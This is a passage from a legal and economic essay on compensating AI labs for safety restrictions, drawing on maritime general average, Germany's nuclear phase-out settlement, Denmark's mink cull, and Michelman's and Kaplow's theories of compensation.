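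The remaining possibility is that nobody compensates the firm, so its shareholders bear the loss. The main argument for this is that the firm was the source of the danger. Another is that shareholders knew the risk and could spread their money over many companies, whereas a homeowner such as Vicki Baker could not spread hers over many houses.

### General average

*General average*, the maritime rule for sharing the loss of cargo thrown overboard, is a very old way of dividing a deliberate loss among the people it saves. "Average" comes from a medieval word for a loss, according to *CMI Guidelines Relating to General Average* (2022), a guide from Comité Maritime International, the federation of national maritime law associations. Most shipping contracts adopt a standard text, the York-Antwerp Rules. The *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* apply when someone intentionally and reasonably makes an extraordinary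 sacrifice to save the property on a common voyage from peril.

Suppose a ship worth $6 million carries cargo A, worth $3 million, and cargo B, worth $1 million. The crew throws B overboard and the ship reaches port. The loss is $1 million out of $10 million, so each owner bears 10 percent of what they had at stake.

| | Value at stake | Share of the loss | Payment | Left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
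| Ship | $6 million | $0.6 million | pays $0.6 million | $5.4 million |
| Cargo A | $3 million | $0.3 million | pays $0.3 million | $2.7 million |
| Cargo B | $1 million | $0.1 million | receives $0.9 million | $0.9 million |

B's owner bears part of the loss, which may seem harsh, because B would have sunk with the ship anyway. Also, if the other two paid the whole $1 million, the ship's owner would end up with about $5.33 million and A's owner with $2.67 million, while B's owner alone would have lost nothing.

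Under the rules, nobody can claim for cutting away wreckage that was already effectively lost, which resembles the argument that Surocco's house was about to burn anyway. Fault does not affect the calculation, but cargo owners may be able to refuse to contribute if the shipowner caused the danger by breaking the contract. An AI lab whose carelessness made a shutdown necessary would be in that shipowner's position.

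The rules also exclude losses from delay and "loss of market". Under a similar rule for AI, a lab could claim for a model that officials erased, but not for customers it lost to rivals during a pause. Those lost customers would be most of what a pause cost many labs.

### Shares when everyone's life is at stake

General average counts only property. If a restriction averted a catastrophe, most of what it saved would be lives, so someone would have to decide how to count them.

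Suppose a justified ban costs a lab $8 billion and the world has eight billion people. If every life counts equally, each person's share is $1, and each of the lab's shareholders bears $1 of their loss. If shares instead follow property, as they do in maritime law, and the world's property is worth $500 trillion, each owner bears $16 for every $1 million they own. Someone with $1,000 would owe less than two cents.

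Equal shares would burden poor people more, because a dollar is trivial to a shareholder but a large part of a day's income for some people. Equal shares may still look more faithful to the idea behind general average, since everyone stood to lose the same thing. But contributions can rise with income without implying that a rich person's life is worth more. Countries already fund fire departments through taxes that rise with income or property, and people don't generally think these taxes put a price on each household's survival.

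Under either way of counting, a safe lab would bear only a proportionate share of its loss. A government lawyer might argue that the lab lost nothing because it would have perished with everyone else, but the cargo thrown overboard would also have sunk, and its owner still bears only a proportionate share. By the property measure, a lab worth $1 trillion would bear $16 million of its $8 billion loss.

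The analogy is weakest on whether the sacrifice worked. Under the York-Antwerp Rules, contributions depend on the value of the property that survives to the end of the voyage, so the owner of something that sinks the next day pays nothing. Nobody will ever know whether a particular ban saved the world, so contributions to a lab would be more like insurance premiums, which people pay because of a risk. This uncertainty need not change anyone's share, though. If the chance of disaster was only 1 percent, everyone gained a hundredth as much as if disaster had been certain, so each person's share of the total gain is the same.

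### Taxpayers at home and beneficiaries abroad

American taxpayers would probably pay for an American ban. Americans are roughly 4 percent of the world's people, so their equal share of an $8 billion loss would be $340 million. If countries contributed in proportion to income, the American share would be about $2 billion. If Americans paid the full $8 billion, each would pay about $23.50, and most of the money would in effect be a gift to people abroad.

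A shipowner can usually refuse to hand over cargo until the cargo's owner provides security for the contribution. But a government that makes the world safer cannot withhold that benefit from countries that do not pay, so each country has a reason to wait for another to act.

Other countries could reply that they owe nothing for being spared a danger that American labs created. This reply is strong if the restricted lab was the danger, just as the owner of a vicious dog cannot charge the neighbors for chaining it up. It is much weaker if the United States stops a careful lab to persuade China to halt a reckless one, because other countries would then benefit from a sacrifice by people who had not threatened them. A treaty could set each member's contribution to a shared fund in advance, perhaps in proportion to national income. MIRI's draft has no such fund and leaves payment to each government.

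### Germany's nuclear operators

Germany decided in 2002 to end nuclear power. Each plant had no fixed closing date but received an allowance of electricity it could still generate, which its owner could transfer to a newer plant. In December 2010, under a new government, parliament increased the allowances enough to keep the plants running for 12 more years on average. Three months later, reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan. In July 2011 parliament canceled the increase and set a closing date for every plant.

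Several operators complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in December 2016. The court's press release, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), explains that the judges found no expropriation because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the plants. American judges reasoned similarly about the gold mines in *Central Eureka*. The German judges also accepted that parliament could react to Fukushima, even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors, because a high-risk technology depends on public acceptance.

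A German law that is not an expropriation can still require a settlement if the burden on an owner would otherwise be disproportionate. The judges decided this separately for each kind of loss:

- For the extra allowances of 2010, the state owed nothing. They were a political grant that the companies had done nothing to earn, and the companies had only had them for a few months.
- For the 2002 allowances, the state owed something, because they were themselves compensation for the original phase-out. Two companies could not use theirs up before the closing dates, while their competitors could.
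- For money that companies had invested between December 8, 2010, and March 16, 2011, the state also had to provide a settlement, because parliament itself had encouraged them to rely on longer operation.

Compensation could be less than the full loss. A draft law from Germany's environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium 2018) cites the judges' statement that a settlement need only be large enough to make the burden reasonable. Parliament passed the law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the law had not met the state's obligation.

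The government and the companies settled in 2021. The settlement set a price of €33.22 per megawatt-hour for electricity the companies could no longer generate, according to the environment ministry's summary, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. For that electricity, the German government paid €1.425 billion to Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, and €860 million to RWE. It paid another €142.5 million to three companies for the investments, for a total of about €2.43 billion.

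Vattenfall's rival E.ON also paid, because it could still use some of Vattenfall's allowance. It bought 13 million megawatt-hours at €13.92 each, or €181 million, and the state added the remaining €19.30 per megawatt-hour. This is a good way to make a competitor pay for what it gains. A government that gave each lab an allowance of computing power for training could similarly let a lab that stopped training sell its unused share. The total computing power used would have to stay within a safe limit, and the buyer would have to be at least as careful as the seller.

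Under the German approach, a lab's best claim would come from a promise the legislature itself had made. If parliament gave labs five years of limited training to soften a ban and then shortened the period to two, the labs would resemble the operators with their 2002 allowances. A lab that had only assumed training would stay legal would have a much weaker claim, because the judges said owners generally have no protection against changes in the rules for business.

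### Denmark's mink farmers

In November 2020 the Danish government ordered farmers to kill all of the country's mink, about 15 million animals. The coronavirus was spreading and mutating on the farms, and officials feared a new variant might defeat the vaccines then in development. *State Aid SA.61945 (2021/N)* (2021), the European Commission decision that approved the payments, describes about 1,100 farms. Officials had already marked 460 for culling because they were infected or close to an infected farm. The national order added roughly 640 farms whose animals were not known to pose any danger.

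The Danish constitution requires full compensation for expropriation. The justice ministry, Justitsministeriet (2020), told parliament that a measure is usually less likely to count as expropriation if it averts a danger from the property itself. It cited a Supreme Court ruling that the owner of an infectious herd had no constitutional claim, partly because farmers themselves gain when the state stops a disease, and partly because the owner had already received some compensation.

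The political parties agreed in January 2021 to pay full compensation whether or not a court later found the measure to be an expropriation, according to the food ministry (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2022). Farmers who gave up their business would receive ten years of expected income plus the remaining value of their buildings and equipment, which the state took over. Farmers who meant to start again would receive only their fixed costs while the ban lasted.

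The agreement was expected to cost between 15.6 and 18.8 billion kroner. B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026) reports a more recent estimate of 29.1 billion, which is over $4 billion and nearly 5,000 kroner for each person in Denmark. The last cases should end in 2028, almost eight years after the cull. The Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2025) puts compensation for closed businesses at 17.3 billion kroner, including 4 billion for suppliers and other dependent firms. Demolition and administration account for another 7.4 billion, about a quarter of the total.

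Danish taxpayers bore all of this cost, although the Commission describes the aim as protecting human health worldwide. Denmark also acted in its own interest, because officials feared that other countries would isolate it. Britain barred visitors from Denmark on November 7.

Denmark's compensation for its mink cull is the closest precedent for paying AI firms generously, and it goes further than Nozick, Thomson or American takings law would require. Customers, suppliers and owners of infected herds all received money. But the compensation was a political choice, made for a small industry by a government that had ordered the cull without legal authority. Courthouse News reports that some politicians who had supported the scheme later thought the compensation excessive.

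### Market value, money spent and disadvantage

The three usual measures can give very different results for the same firm. Suppose officials stop a training run after the lab has spent $400 million that it cannot recover. The finished model had an 80 percent chance of earning $1.5 billion beyond the remaining costs and a 20 percent chance of only covering them. By market value, the lab should receive about $1.2 billion, which is what the run was worth to a buyer when it was stopped. By money already spent, it should receive $400 million. By Nozick's measure of disadvantage, it should receive nothing, as long as it can still sell its other models.

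Market value is the best measure of what the owner lost. It works well for chips, which people regularly buy and sell, but badly for a half-finished model, because nobody sells one and the lab has most of the relevant information. The mink cases show how many arguments valuation can cause. Danish officials priced skins at 332.75 kroner each, the average for 2010 to 2019 without the best and worst years. They rejected the 2019 price, the lowest of the decade, as misleading. The Local quotes a breeder who wanted 2021 prices for destroyed skins, since that was when he would have sold them. Other farmers asked for money for animals they had planned to add.

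Money already spent is much easier to check, because a lab has invoices and records of computing time. Germany also used this measure when it paid for investments that the 2011 law had made worthless. But it takes no account of quality. A lab that wasted $400 million on a run that was going badly would receive as much as a lab that spent the same amount on a run that was about to succeed.

The measure of compensation should probably depend on what the government did. If it seizes chips or erases a safe model, market value is appropriate because the owner has lost something that already existed. If it stops a lawful training run partway, repaying the money spent returns the lab to its position before it relied on the old law, without making taxpayers cover the profits it hoped to make. Disadvantage is the best measure of hardship, and using it would direct limited funds to researchers and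 small businesses that have no good alternative.

### Prices that assume the dangerous product would be sold

The $1.2 billion figure is based on the assumption that the lab could have released its model. The assessor should ignore the ban itself, just as courts valuing condemned land ignore any price drop caused by the government's project.

The danger should still lower the price, as it did for the dog that might have been rabid. If the model had a 0.1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, a buyer liable for that damage would offer at most $700 million for the run. At a 1 percent chance, no sensible buyer would take the run even for free.

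Compensation would then depend on an estimate of the danger, and experts could disagree. If one put the risk at 0.1 percent and another at 1 percent, the lab would be owed $700 million by the first estimate and nothing by the second. A government could avoid this dispute by repaying the lab's costs instead, but it might then pay for a model whose risks to the world outweighed its benefits.

Denmark made no such deduction. It used prices from years when mink posed no known danger to vaccines, and it counted income from skins produced as late as 2029. Jyllands-Posten's *Regeringen stopper al minkavl i Danmark* (2026) reports that mink have since joined the EU's list of invasive species, which bans breeding them from 2027 unless a country obtains an exemption. In October 2026 the government announced that it would not seek one and that Denmark's seven remaining farms must close by August 2029.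 The state may therefore have paid for several years of income that farmers could not lawfully have earned, though Denmark might have fought harder for an exemption had 1,100 farms still been open.

### Michelman on demoralization and Kaplow on overinvestment

Economic arguments about compensation focus less on what a particular owner deserves than on how other people will respond. The law professor Frank Michelman's *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967) compares two costs. *Demoralization costs* arise when a government leaves losers unpaid. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathizers, and the production lost when people who fear similar treatment work or invest less. *Settlement costs* are the time and money needed to work out whom to pay and how much. They exclude the payments themselves, which only transfer money.

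Michelman's rule is to pay when settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs, and to abandon the measure if its net benefit is smaller than both. If a restriction has a net benefit of $5 billion, demoralization would cost $2 billion and settlement would cost $500 million, the government should restrict and pay. If settlement would instead cost $3 billion, it should restrict without paying. If the net benefit were only $300 million, it should not restrict.

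For a few large labs, settlement costs would be small relative to the sums in dispute, but it is less clear how demoralized anyone would be. Michelman thought that losses a majority deliberately imposes disturb people more than accidents do, and a ban aimed at five companies is deliberate. But investors who had heard the labs' own warnings would hardly be shocked. If a ban without compensation discouraged people from building more models of the same dangerous kind, that would also be an advantage. The damage would be much greater if harmless organizations, such as the university in the earlier example, feared losing their computers too.

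Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that promising compensation does harm because it removes a firm's reason to consider the risk that the law will change. He thought firms should take that risk into account, just as they ordinarily do the risk that customers will stop wanting their products.

Suppose a lab has $10 billion to spend on one of two clusters:

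- A cluster built for huge training runs will be worth $12 billion if such runs stay legal and $4 billion if a government bans them.
- A cluster built for serving customers will be worth $10.5 billion either way.

If the chance of a ban is 30 percent, the training cluster is worth $9.6 billion on average, so the lab should build the other cluster. If the government promises to cover any loss from a ban, the training cluster is worth $12 billion for certain, and the lab will build it. Even a promise to refund only its cost raises the average to $11.4 billion. Publicly funded compensation would therefore encourage labs to build clusters that the government might have to ban.

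Kaplow's argument is very strong for future investment, but it has little bearing on money a firm spent before anyone could foresee a ban, since the firm can no longer change that decision. He also treats a new law as a risk like any other, but governments, unlike customers who change their minds, sometimes retaliate against firms they dislike, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. A duty to pay compensation gives officials one reason to be careful with that power.

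A cut-off date resolves much of the disagreement. Germany paid for investments made during a period of about three months when the law had encouraged them. Denmark paid only farmers whose businesses were active on June 15, 2020, around the time the virus reached its mink. An AI law could likewise pay for chips that firms bought before limits on training were a serious prospect, and for nothing bought afterward. Legislators would have to choose a date that had already passed, because announcing a future date would start a rush to buy.

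### Whether payment is affordable and buys consent

Some people would object that a duty to pay would make safety rules impossible. In November, Anthropic alone was seeking a valuation equal to about a fifth of what the US government spends in a year. If Congress had to buy out every leading lab at market value before closing it, Congress would probably close none of them, and a catastrophe could follow for lack of money.

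This is a good argument against paying full market value for total bans, but it is weaker against smaller payments for partial ones. It also tends to exaggerate the cost to society. If a ban prevents $50 billion of expected harm and costs the labs $20 billion, the country is $30 billion better off whether or not taxpayers reimburse the labs. Payment adds only the cost of administration and of raising taxes. A treasury may still struggle to pay, because the avoided harm does not show up as revenue and some of the benefit goes abroad.

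Defenders of payment reply that it buys cooperation. In Germany, operators who received money withdrew their lawsuits and an arbitration claim in Washington. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* quotes a senior official as saying the price was far below what the companies had expected. The environmental group BUND thought it much too high. Denmark paid mink farmers a bonus for killing their animals quickly. AI labs' cooperation might be worth more than mink farmers', because the labs have knowledge that inspectors would need and their engineers could probably find ways around a rule they resented.

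Accepting payment is not the same as consenting to the infringement. Coleman and Kraus describe a classical liberal view on which a right gives its owner control over something. If someone may take the thing and pay afterward, the payment protects its value, but the owner has lost control of it. Coleman and Kraus reject this view as a general theory of rights, along with the economic view that rights protect only well-being, but the point about consent seems correct. The German companies consented to the settlement, because they could have kept suing, but not to the closing dates. Similarly, a lab that accepts $400 million after a ban has agreed to stop arguing about money, but it may still think the ban was a terrible mistake.

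If a government wants real consent, it has to offer the money first and let the firm refuse, as Thomson thought it should when there is time. But once a government has bought out one risky project, other firms have a reason to start risky projects and wait for an offer.

### Labs that might gain from a slowdown

All these calculations assume that a restricted firm loses money, but in 2026 some critics of an AI slowdown argued that the largest labs would gain from it. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports their concern that a slowdown would consolidate the power of frontier labs just as others were trying to catch up.

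Suppose each of three leading labs earns $20 billion a year from customers and spends $18 billion of it on research, mostly to avoid falling behind the other two. Each has $2 billion left. If a rule cuts each lab's research spending to $6 billion and customers stay, each has $14 billion left. Without the rule, better models might have brought each lab another $10 billion a year, but that would have left it with $12 billion, still less than under the rule.

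This is also why agreements between rivals to hold back raise suspicion under competition law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The request shows that an assessor should not assume that a lab would lose money by slowing down. It does not prove that the companies are after profit, since firms motivated only by safety would need the same exemption.

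The assessor should compare a lab's expected profits with and without the restriction, counting gains as well as losses. Similarly, when a government takes part of a farm for a road, American courts may subtract the value the road adds to the rest of the farm from the compensation. Under a general slowdown, a leading lab could be owed nothing because its gains could offset its losses.

The challengers would then be the firms with a real loss, because they had raised money to overtake the leaders and no longer could. If a legislature decided to compensate them, it could charge the labs whose lead it had protected. Virginia did much the same when it taxed apple trees to pay the owners of cedars. Incumbents would object that they had not asked for the protection, although some have asked Congress to limit the pace of development.
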